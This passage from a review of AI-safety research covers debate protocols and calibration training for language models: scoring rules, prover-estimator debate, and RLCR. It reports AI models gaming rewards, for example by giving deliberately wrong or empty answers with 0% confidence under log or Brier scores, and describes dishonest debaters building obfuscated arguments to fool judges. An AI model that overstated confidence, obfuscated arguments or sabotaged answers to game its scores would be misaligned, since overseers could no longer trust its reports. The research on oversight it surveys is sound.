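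$$kq-(q-p)^2-p(1-p).$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is k − 2(q − p), so the adviser does best by stating q = p + k/2, or 100% if that sum exceeds 1. With p = 0.6 and k = 0.2, it states 70%. The ten extra percentage points add 0.02 to its expected reward for persuasion and subtract 0.01 for inaccuracy. The proof that the Brier score is proper applies only when nothing else in the reward depends on the stated probability.

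If the log score in bits replaces the Brier penalty, the best statement satisfies

$$q = p + k\ln 2\; q(1-q).$$

The last term shrinks as q approaches 1, so the adviser exaggerates less when it is nearly certain. The table uses k = 0.2 for both rules, but a Brier point and a bit are different units, so the columns do not represent equal pressure to persuade. The contrast between the patterns does not depend on the pressure being equal.

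| Evidence supports | Best statement, Brier score plus persuasion | Best statement, log score plus persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 63% |
| 80% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 100% | 91% |
| 98% | 100% | 98.2% |

A judge who knows that k is 0.2 can undo most of the damage under the Brier score by subtracting ten percentage points, the kind of correction Lichtendahl and Winkler have in mind. But every adviser whose evidence supports 90% or more says 100%, so no correction can distinguish a claim with a one-in-ten chance of being wrong from one with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Even when the bonus is much smaller, with k at 0.04, the nearly certain adviser in Barnes and Christiano's example does best under the Brier score by saying 100%.

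The size of k in practice depends on how much judges respond to confidence. AI models respond to it. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and each was more likely to switch to the other's answer when the other was more confident. A model that kept its own answer did not become less confident after criticism. But in 577 cases, the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence.

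Both the accuracy of a stated probability and how judges and opponents use it matter. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains debating models by reinforcement learning to state calibrated confidence. It also trains them to use each other's stated confidence, because a model may ignore an accurate number or react to it badly.

### Confidence during a debate

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested whether facing an opponent lowers an adviser's confidence when that confidence isn't scored. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, held 60 debates on six policy motions. In each debate, both sides gave an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, both sides privately bet between 0 and 100 on their own chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to about 100.

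The average opening bet, made before either side had seen the other's case, was 72.9. The average rose after each exchange. By the end, both sides put their chances of winning at 75% or more in 61.7% of the debates.

Some of the opening confidence might have been reasonable if models thought they were facing a weaker opponent. Prasad and Nguyen therefore had each model debate a copy of itself. Confidence started lower but rose by about as much as before. It rose even when the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

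| Opponent | Opening bet | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| A copy of itself | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy of itself, told the odds were 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| A copy of itself, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

Average confidence rose less, from 67.0 to 70.1, when Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider why they might lose as well as why they might win.

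These bets measure a debater's confidence that it will win, which can differ from its confidence that a claim is true. Prasad and Nguyen also couldn't establish who had won each debate, because their AI jurors disagreed and gave different verdicts on identical debates. The overconfidence is still clear, because if both sides say 83%, their average Brier penalty is 0.36 whoever wins, compared with 0.25 if both say 50%.

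The experiment is less informative about deliberate overstatement. When a model debating its copy wrote a numerical estimate in its private reasoning, it bet more than that estimate about 15% of the time, and making the bets public hardly changed this rate. The prompts asked models to think of the bets as dollars, but no reward depended on them. The results show that unscored confidence rises during argument, but they don't show how a model trained on its scores would behave.

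Confidence in factual claims is little more reliable. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), AI agents discussed claims over several rounds. Their second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers given with 90–100% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers given with 60–70% confidence. An adviser that says 95% and is right 58% of the time has an average Brier penalty of 0.38, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Discussion helped a little. The chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than an incorrect one (50% is chance) rose from 53.5% in the first round to 60.6% in the second.

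### Do people punish advisers who overclaim?

A formal score would be less necessary if judges already penalized overstatement, and people sometimes do. In an experiment from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), two witnesses testified about a car accident. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, people at first found the more confident witness more credible. Once people learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) argue that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence of how well the two match.

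Other experiments had found that overconfident people kept their status after others learned of their poor performance. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, attribute the conflict to whether the confidence was tied to a specific claim. In one of their experiments, 302 people acted as managers and compared a confident adviser with a cautious one, each of whom had made one good business decision and one bad one. Some managers watched a video and read a statement of each adviser's confidence, some watched only the video, and some watched it without sound, so that they could not connect the confident manner to a particular decision.

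| How the adviser showed confidence | Chose the confident adviser before the results | Chose the confident adviser after the results | Believed the confident adviser about a further decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written statement and video | 71% | 42% | 32% |
| Video with sound | 83% | 45% | 38% |
| Silent video | 73% | 56% | 57% |

Managers turned against the confident adviser only when they could link the adviser's confidence to the decision that went wrong. When they couldn't, the adviser had what Tenney and colleagues call "plausible deniability". Asking an AI adviser for a probability on each claim removes some of that deniability, but if the protocol scores only the number, the adviser can still say 70% in an emphatic tone.

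The penalty was also modest compared with the initial advantage. Among managers who read the written statements, the confident adviser would still win more than half of all choices unless the managers learned the results at least 72% of the time. This calculation is rough, and the 42% was not significantly different from an even split, but it suggests how often managers must learn the results before overclaiming stops helping an adviser get chosen.

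In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied whether people saw the results at all. Participants guessed strangers' weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser, whose confidence averaged either 95% or 30%. The adviser was right five times in a row for some people and wrong five times in a row for others. In the first experiment, all 184 people saw the results. They gave the lowest credibility ratings to the confident adviser who was always wrong, with an average of 2.23, compared with 2.84 for the hesitant adviser who was always wrong. But the adviser's confidence had no significant effect on how far people moved their guesses towards the advice.

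In a second experiment with 377 people, those who received no feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's answer and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's, whether or not the advice was right. Others could pay to see the results, and fewer did when the adviser was confident.

Even the free feedback concerned an extreme case, since few advisers who claim 95% confidence are wrong five times in a row. An adviser that says 95% when its evidence supports 70% gets all of its first five claims right about one time in six, and a casual observer may never notice the exaggeration. Sah and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Price and Stone that comes closer to ordinary overstatement. Two advisers predicted whether stocks would rise or fall, and one added 15 percentage points to the other's confidence, for example saying 80% when the other said 65%. Both were right in 18 of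 24 cases, and people preferred the one who exaggerated. If 65% was the correct probability, saying 80% would have added 0.0225 to the expected Brier penalty for that prediction.

Concern for reputation restrains some advisers. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) found that leaders in an experimental joint venture sometimes held back potentially profitable advice to invest to protect their credibility with followers. But wanting to seem accurate does not give an adviser the same incentive as a proper score. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert whose audience compares each report with the outcome. The expert still typically does better by not reporting truthfully, and can credibly convey only part of what they know. If everyone expects rain, for example, an expert with weak private evidence of sunshine may still forecast rain, because that forecast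 is more likely to look right.

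## Letting an opponent bet against stated probabilities

Scoring debaters' probabilities removes their reason to exaggerate, but an honest probability may still give the judge very little information. Barnes and Christiano found this in the same physics debates that led them to adopt scoring. A dishonest debater could split a false answer into many plausible steps, only a few of them wrong, and neither debater would know which. The honest debater could then say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem and had no solution to it.

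They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Quick tests show that such a number has factors, but finding them is much harder, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors. It picks a suitable number X and argues in two steps that there is no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one step is false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. The honest debater can answer with a proof that the quick test works. The dishonest debater then replies that this proof contains an error it can't locate. A judge who checks a few steps of either argument will almost certainly find them all correct.

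Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain why an error in a short proof is easier to find than a factor. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those were harder to tell from honest ones. To build one, the debater picks a subclaim with about a 50% chance of being true, then argues that it is true and that it implies the false answer. The first step fails if the subclaim is false, and the second fails if it is true, because a truth can't imply a falsehood. The debater can split each step again in the same way. In formal logic, ten rounds produce 1,024 steps, exactly one of them false, and a judge who checks 100 at random has less than a 10% chance of finding it.

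Proper scoring does little to discourage overconfidence about near-certain steps. If a step has a 99.9% chance of being true, a debater who states 99.99% scores on average only 0.002 bits worse under the log score than one who states 99.9%. Proper scoring also doesn't stop a debater from defending a false conclusion while stating an honest probability for every step.

### How the bet works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover answers a question and defends the answer. The estimator states the probability that each part of the defence is true, and the prover bets against those probabilities. The estimator only has to state probabilities that the prover can't profitably bet against, so it doesn't have to find a false step.

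A debate runs as follows.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small fixed reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
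3. The estimator states probabilities for the subclaims.
4. A random draw from these new probabilities makes each subclaim provisionally true or false. An agreed rule, such as "the claim is true if every subclaim is true", turns the result into an outcome for the claim, which settles the prover's bet.
5. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue, and the debate returns to step 2 with a higher stake.
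6. Once the subclaims are simple enough, the judge decides whether the last one is true, and this settles the final bet.

In each round the prover gains, and the estimator loses,

$$\text{stake}\times a\,(y-q),$$

where q is the estimator's probability, y is the outcome (1 or 0), and a is the prover's chosen direction: +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". This is the payoff from buying or selling a share that pays 1 if the claim is true, at a price set by the estimator. At a price of 0.9 and a stake of 1, buying gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false.

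Unlike the Brier score, the formula does not by itself make honesty the estimator's best policy, so it is not a proper scoring rule. If the evidence supports p, the estimator's expected loss is a(p − q), which is linear in q and has no minimum at the honest value. Suppose the evidence supports 70% and the prover always says "too low". The estimator then does best by stating 100%, which earns it 0.3 per claim on average, until the prover notices and starts saying "too high". The expected loss becomes |p − q|, which is zero only at the honest probability, if and only if the prover always picks the right direction.

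A well-informed opponent's bets can penalize exaggerated confidence more heavily than the Brier score does, at least near certainty. An estimator that states 99.99% when the evidence supports 98% loses 0.02 per bet on average, about fifty times what the exaggeration adds to its expected Brier penalty. But an opponent who can't tell which way the estimator has erred gains nothing on average, however large the error.

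The bet reveals little about the prover's own confidence. A prover who thinks a claim is 91% likely and one who thinks it is 99.9% likely will both buy at 90%. The prover also gives its original answer as a yes or no, without a probability, so the protocol cannot measure how much the prover overstated its confidence in that answer.

Each debate requires checking the truth of only one small claim. The earlier bets test whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent with each other. If the estimator gives a claim 50% and then gives its subclaims probabilities that together imply 35%, a prover who bet that 50% was too high gains 0.15 times the stake on average.

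### One false step among ten

Factoring is an example of how this helps against obfuscation. A product of two different primes has exactly one prime factor below its square root. Suppose the prover claims that such a number has no prime factor in that range, and splits the numbers up to the square root into ten smaller ranges that seem equally likely to contain one. This gives ten subclaims of the form "this range contains no prime factor". One of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator knows from the quick test that the main claim is false, so it gives that claim 0%. It gives each subclaim 90%, because the factor seems equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges.

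Imagine first that the judge can check a whole range directly. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the range contains no factor, the estimator's error is 0.1, and the prover gains 0.1. The tenth time, the prover has picked the false subclaim by accident and loses 0.9. Its average gain is

$$0.9\times 0.1-0.1\times 0.9=0.$$

If the ranges are too large to check, the prover splits its chosen range into ten again. The factor has a 10% chance of being in that range, so the estimator gives each smaller range a 1% chance of containing it and states 99% confidence that it doesn't. This reduces the estimator's error on a true subclaim from 0.1 to 0.01, and a third split would reduce it to 0.001. The stakes rise as the debate goes on, but the prover gains nothing from higher stakes because its bet averages zero.

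The estimator must assign a joint probability to each of the 1,024 combinations of true and false for the ten subclaims, although most can be zero. It needs these to say that exactly one subclaim is false. If it instead treated the subclaims as independent and gave each 90%, it would imply a 35% chance that all ten were true. It would then lose to a prover who had said its 0% for the main claim was too low.

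All this assumes that the prover knows no more than the estimator. A prover who knew which range held the factor could give the wrong answer on purpose, steer the debate to that range and bet that 90% was too high, gaining 0.9. A reader of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which describes the protocol in plainer terms, asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is. Irving replied that the two debaters must be similar models, with the estimator able to see what the prover sees. He said the protocol would fail against a stronger or very different prover.

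### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the protocol is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover receives at least a fixed minimum reward on average, whatever the estimator does, if it answers correctly, knows the answer to every subclaim and uses a stable argument. Soundness means that a prover can't gain by being dishonest. For any strategy the prover adopts, even one that uses an unstable or obfuscated argument, some estimator can hold its average reward to roughly that same minimum multiplied by the fraction of questions the prover answers correctly. Together, these results imply that a prover facing an estimator that has fully adapted to it gets the most reward by answering almost every question correctly.

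An argument is stable if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a number the designer chooses in advance. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority do. The conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are overturned, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can become a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

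The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round to offset how much the estimator can shrink its error. Suppose the estimator denies a true conclusion. To stay consistent, it must also misstate the probabilities of the subclaims. It can spread the error among them, but stability means its largest error shrinks by at most a factor of ρ. The stake has grown by the same factor, so the honest prover can bet on the subclaim with the largest error and win at least as much as in the previous round. By the end, the estimator has lost at least ρ times what it saved by denying the conclusion.

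If the stake in the last round is 1, the honest prover's guaranteed reward for an argument with d levels of splitting is only 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and d = 3, it is 1/256. A developer would need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to learn much about honesty from the rewards. That is still fewer than the 1,000 bottom-level claims in an argument that splits ten ways three times.

In training with this protocol, a dishonest prover may still do well on a particular question, because soundness is an average over many questions. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one with a form of gradient descent that needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that no one can run it. Their limit on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(3n) for n subclaims, which exceeds a billion when n is 10. The estimator's computation is therefore comparable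 to the prover's only if each claim has few subclaims.

The theorem has also changed since 2025. The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main proof. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Correct arguments that lose

Blanket doubt protects the estimator against false arguments, but it can also make the estimator reject true ones. For example, ten subclaims may all be true and necessary, like the lemmas of a correct proof. The estimator can still treat them as it treated the ten ranges, giving the conclusion 0% and each subclaim 90% on the grounds that one of them must be wrong. The honest prover says "too low" and wins its final bet every time, but it wins only 0.1, or 0.01 with two levels of splitting.

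The table gives the prover's reward for a correct argument of this kind in a protocol designed for ρ = 4. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so it does better with the smaller reward.

| Levels of splitting | Estimator accepts the correct argument | Estimator doubts every subclaim a little |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0156 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0039 | 0.001 |

With two or more levels, the estimator does better by rejecting a correct argument. This hedging loses the estimator little because no single subclaim's probability is far from the truth. Designing the protocol for ρ = 10 would again leave the estimator nothing to gain from such doubt. But the developer would then need about as many debates as there are bottom-level claims, and would save nothing over checking them all.

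Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol rejects both true and false unstable arguments because it can't tell them apart, and they regard this as erring on the side of safety. They also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. A prover needs only one stable argument, and may be able to find one by gathering independent evidence. For example, a programmer defending a large piece of code can supply enough tests that the case still holds if any one of them is doubted. For mathematics, where every step is necessary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs.

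Beth Barnes, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the mathematics was impressive, but didn't consider the paper a "substantial update" on whether such arguments are a problem, and thought its title misleading. Anyone can avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, so the difficulty had always been to accept the honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. Barnes didn't think the protocol could do that for the examples in the original 2020 post.

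Barnes also objected that the protocol, under the 2025 definition of stability, ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition lets errors grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so short chains of necessary steps can now pass, though with a tradeoff. The objection still holds for long chains. The theorem's main contribution is to show that an estimator with limited computing power can prevent a dishonest prover from gaining anything from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

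Barnes sees two remaining hopes. One is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, because debaters can't easily construct them or because most of what debaters know has a short, stable argument behind it. The other is that someone may design a protocol that detects whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. They would know for the proof of the primality test, but not for the ten ranges. Irving agreed, and added that most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

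### Spot checks in place of probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), co-written by four of the researchers behind prover-estimator debate, proposes a simpler protocol that works for the same class of arguments. The second debater no longer states probabilities. Instead, the first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first debater loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random to debate next. At the end, the judge checks a single claim.

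Suppose the first debater says that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion, and that a majority is enough. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be wrong or misdescribed, so checking one of the 66 at random finds a bad paper at least a quarter of the time. If the first debater claims only 50 supporting papers, a single bad paper could remove the majority, and the second debater would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules, the second debater can object to the argument instead. For arguments that combine subclaims in more complicated ways, Li and colleagues calculate which subclaims to sample more often.

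A false answer loses each debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where d is the number of levels, whatever the first debater does. With ρ at 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so a false answer would lose at least one of 300 debates on the same question more than 99% of the time. By comparison, an argument that splits 99 ways at each of three levels has about 970,000 bottom-level claims.

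The new guarantee holds for each question, not only on average as before. Honesty is also now each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Under the earlier protocol, the estimator had to adapt to the prover it faced, which Li and colleagues expect to be harder to achieve in training.

But the new protocol accepts no more arguments than the old one. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this general kind can do substantially better if it can only ask the judge questions and receive answers. Barnes's complaint about long chains of necessary steps therefore applies to every such protocol. Li and colleagues leave open whether a design could avoid the limit by making more use of what the second debater knows.

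The new protocol also gives the judge no stated probabilities to score or bet on. It penalizes an adviser for a fragile argument, but not for claiming to be 95% sure when its evidence supports only 70%.

### A test with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the prover-estimator game, which they say no one had done before. The claims concerned long passages from QuALITY, a reading test with multiple-choice questions. The prover and estimator began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge, checking each bottom-level claim several times and taking a majority vote.

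The estimator trained after every batch of debates to minimize its Brier score against the judge models' verdicts. After every fifth batch, reinforcement learning updated the prover, rewarding it for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers. The estimator's training differs considerably from the protocol as written, where its reward comes from the bets.

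Neither model learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. Its Brier score had fewer extreme spikes than when neither model was learning, but didn't steadily improve. The prover's behaviour barely changed, and its average reward was usually negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the largest ran for only 120 rounds, which took four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it had the passage in its prompt.

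Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale. They think a game may have an honest equilibrium that gradient-based training can't find. This gap is real, since the soundness proof shows only that a good estimator exists, not that training can find it. But their experiment is weak evidence that the gap caused these results.

The estimator learned from the Brier score alone, as a single model trained for calibration would, so its poor calibration is not evidence about the incentive to bet. The prover did not change, which is also hard to reconcile with Guan and Hou's statement that agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Debate training greatly changed the behaviour of both solver and critic in the DeepMind experiments, which used a far more capable model. Model size therefore remains a plausible explanation, and the 8-billion-parameter run was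 too short to rule it out.

Noisy labels could have done similar damage. Guan and Hou report that rewards were only weakly related to correctness. If the judge models had mislabelled 20% of subclaims at random, an estimator whose evidence justified 95% confidence would have minimized its Brier score by stating 77%. If the labels had been no better than coin flips, its best strategy would have been to always state 50%. Guan and Hou don't give the error rate, but they list label noise among their limitations, along with small models, shallow debates and the lack of any test for obfuscated arguments.

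To separate these explanations, they plan to make the labels reliable first, then train the estimator by itself until it is well calibrated, and only then train the prover against it. If a capable prover still failed to become honest under those conditions, the evidence for the structural diagnosis would be much stronger.

### Forecasting the judge

Evan Hubinger's earlier proposal, *AI safety via market making* (2020), also has one model work against another's forecast. The first model forecasts what the judge will believe at the end of the process. The second sees the forecast and gives the judge an argument chosen to move the judge's belief as far from it as possible. The forecaster then revises its forecast, and the two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing. Hubinger would discard the arguing model after training and keep the forecaster.

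Hubinger compares the arguer to a trader who can influence the event being traded. If shares that pay $1 cost 50 cents and the trader has an argument that will raise the probability to 80%, each dollar buys two shares with a total expected value of $1.60. A stable price should therefore reflect every argument that could have moved it, including those no one has made yet.

The forecaster is scored against the judge's later belief. If persuasive arguments would leave the judge 90% sure of a falsehood, the forecaster does best under any strictly proper rule by stating 90%. Prover-estimator debate is open to the same mistake only where the judge rules on the last small claim. Hubinger acknowledges that false arguments may convince the judge more than true ones, and hopes that cross-examining the arguer will expose its lies. The arguer must also care only about its immediate reward, or it may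 release information a little at a time to be rewarded more often.

A commenter pointed out that market making is harder for the judge than debate, because the judge must reach the right conclusion and not just pick the better of two arguments. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers and each argument can add only two numbers. Debaters can narrow their disagreement to one faulty addition in about ten steps, while market making needs about a thousand arguments. The later *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) uses a market among language models, in which a market maker quotes prices and traders buy or sell according to their beliefs. The price settles on what the models collectively believe, which may be wrong.

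## Whether training on scores reduces overconfidence

Guan and Hou's estimator stayed poorly calibrated after training on Brier scores, but small models and noisy labels could explain that. Researchers have tested this kind of training much more thoroughly on models that answer questions without an opponent or judge. In most of these experiments, the training brought stated confidence much closer to accuracy, although large gaps often remained on subjects outside the training data.

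### Why models learn to guess confidently

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model earns the same for a guess whether it claims to be 99% or 10% certain.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured what this does to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and tracked its calibration error. To calculate that error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its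 band.

On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and the calibration error fell from 53 percentage points to 37. The error fell because accuracy rose, not because the model lowered its stated confidence, which was at least 90% for almost every answer. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and the error grew from 40 points to 46. The model looked well calibrated on one of them, CommonsenseQA, but only because its accuracy there, about 90%, happened to match its usual stated confidence.

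### Subtracting the Brier penalty

The alternative that Damani and colleagues propose is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a probability q that the answer is right, and receives

$$y-(q-y)^2,$$

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer stated at 90% earns 0.99, and a wrong one stated at 90% loses 0.81.

It is easy to be perfectly calibrated about an answer one knows to be wrong, so a model might learn to give such answers on purpose. The expected Brier penalty derived earlier, (q − p)² + p(1 − p), shows that this doesn't pay. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

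$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The model's expected reward is highest when it states q = p, and is then p². An answer that is more likely to be right therefore has a higher expected reward. For example, the expected reward is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being right and 0.49 for one with a 70% chance. If the model gives the 70% answer but states 95% confidence, its expected reward falls to 0.43.

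The reward weakens the incentive to be right on hard questions. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence and only 0.2 at 10%, whereas under the ordinary reward it is always 1.

### When deliberate failure pays

Unlike the Brier penalty, a natural-log penalty can reward a model for deliberately answering wrong. A model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, its expected reward is 0. Answering wrong gives the higher expected reward whenever the model's chance of being right is below about 65%.

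Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. At each stated probability q, the penalty when the answer is right minus the penalty when it is wrong must be no larger than the bonus for a right answer. Under the Brier score this difference is (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q, which never exceeds the bonus of 1. Under the log score it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0.

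Even a bounded rule is unsafe if it is weighted too heavily. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, consider a reward with twice the Brier penalty. An honest model with probability p of being correct then has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 50%. They also show that the log score can be made safe by multiplying it by about 0.19 and barring the model from stating probabilities below about 0.5%.

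Training on scores sometimes leads a model to give a wrong answer with 0% confidence instead of trying to answer correctly. Damani and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on a game in which it saw up to five random draws and predicted the next from five options. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. After training with the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. After training with the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 2 points.

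Tan and colleagues found the same behaviour on more realistic questions. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed, and compared its accuracy under different rewards.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
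| Correctness minus the log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the Brier penalty reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it was failing questions selectively. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the last two rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. But on another mathematics set, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, even on problems that the model got right only about a third of the time. The log score also didn't cause a collapse when Damani and colleagues used it on HotpotQA. No one has yet explained when models learn the exploit.

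Training on the score alone is even worse. When Damani and colleagues rewarded a model only for its Brier score, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Because every answer was wrong, this gave it a perfect Brier score of 0.

### What RLCR achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. A third of the questions came with both relevant paragraphs, a third with one and a third with neither, so the model had good reason to be unsure about many of them. The strongest alternative was a second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to read the first model's answers and predict whether they were right.

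| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness only, with confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 7 points | 53.9% | 24 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

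RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the gain came from the reward, and some came from the prompt, which has the model analyse its own uncertainty before stating its confidence. Adding this analysis to a model trained only for correctness reduced its calibration error from 37 points to 34, while a model trained with RLCR had an error of 9 points even without the analysis.

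In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems. The error on mathematics fell from 26 points with the ordinary reward to 10 with RLCR, while accuracy stayed at about 73%. On other subjects, the error fell from 49 points to 25. They acknowledge that these errors are still high.

### The cost in accuracy

Other teams have since run RLCR, and they disagree about whether it makes models less accurate. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. Compared with training for correctness alone, RLCR cut the average calibration error on five tests from 37 points to 14, but it also lowered accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 40.0% to 32.8%.

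Ma and colleagues explain this as a conflict between accuracy and calibration. A model is usually more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so training that makes right answers more likely also tends to raise its average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, the calibration penalty pushes its confidence down. Their method, DCPO, therefore splits each response in two, rewarding the reasoning and answer for correctness and separately rewarding the stated confidence for calibration.

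The AIME result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a year's AIME has 30 problems and the drop amounts to about two of them. On three easier tests, RLCR was slightly more accurate than training for correctness alone, and average accuracy over all five tests fell only from 57.4% to 56.5%. Still, one would expect losses on the hardest problems from a reward that gives little for being right when confidence is low. RLCR also did worse on three programming tests, by 1 to 5 points.

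Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model with RLCR and with DCPO. Its average accuracy on eight mathematics tests was 65.3% with RLCR, 64.7% with DCPO and 64.2% with the ordinary reward. A single reward for accuracy and calibration therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate.

Another flaw in DCPO, which Tan and colleagues point out, is that its confidence reward isn't proper. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the correctness of the response with the fraction of the model's attempts at that question that were right. Suppose the two have equal weight, 70% of attempts are right, and the model can't tell which ones. The target is then 85% for right attempts and 35% for wrong ones. Under the absolute penalty, the model does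 best by always saying 85%, whereas a squared penalty would lead it to say 70%.

### Confidence that training doesn't move

Wang and colleagues found a different problem with RLCR. Before training, the three models they examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than one response in twenty, even though many of their answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does, so a model that almost never states 30% confidence has almost no chance to learn that 30% would have scored better. They prove that the training signal for each confidence level is proportional to how often the model states it.

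After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B was less overconfident overall, but it still used only a few high confidence values and had not learned to recognize hard questions. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

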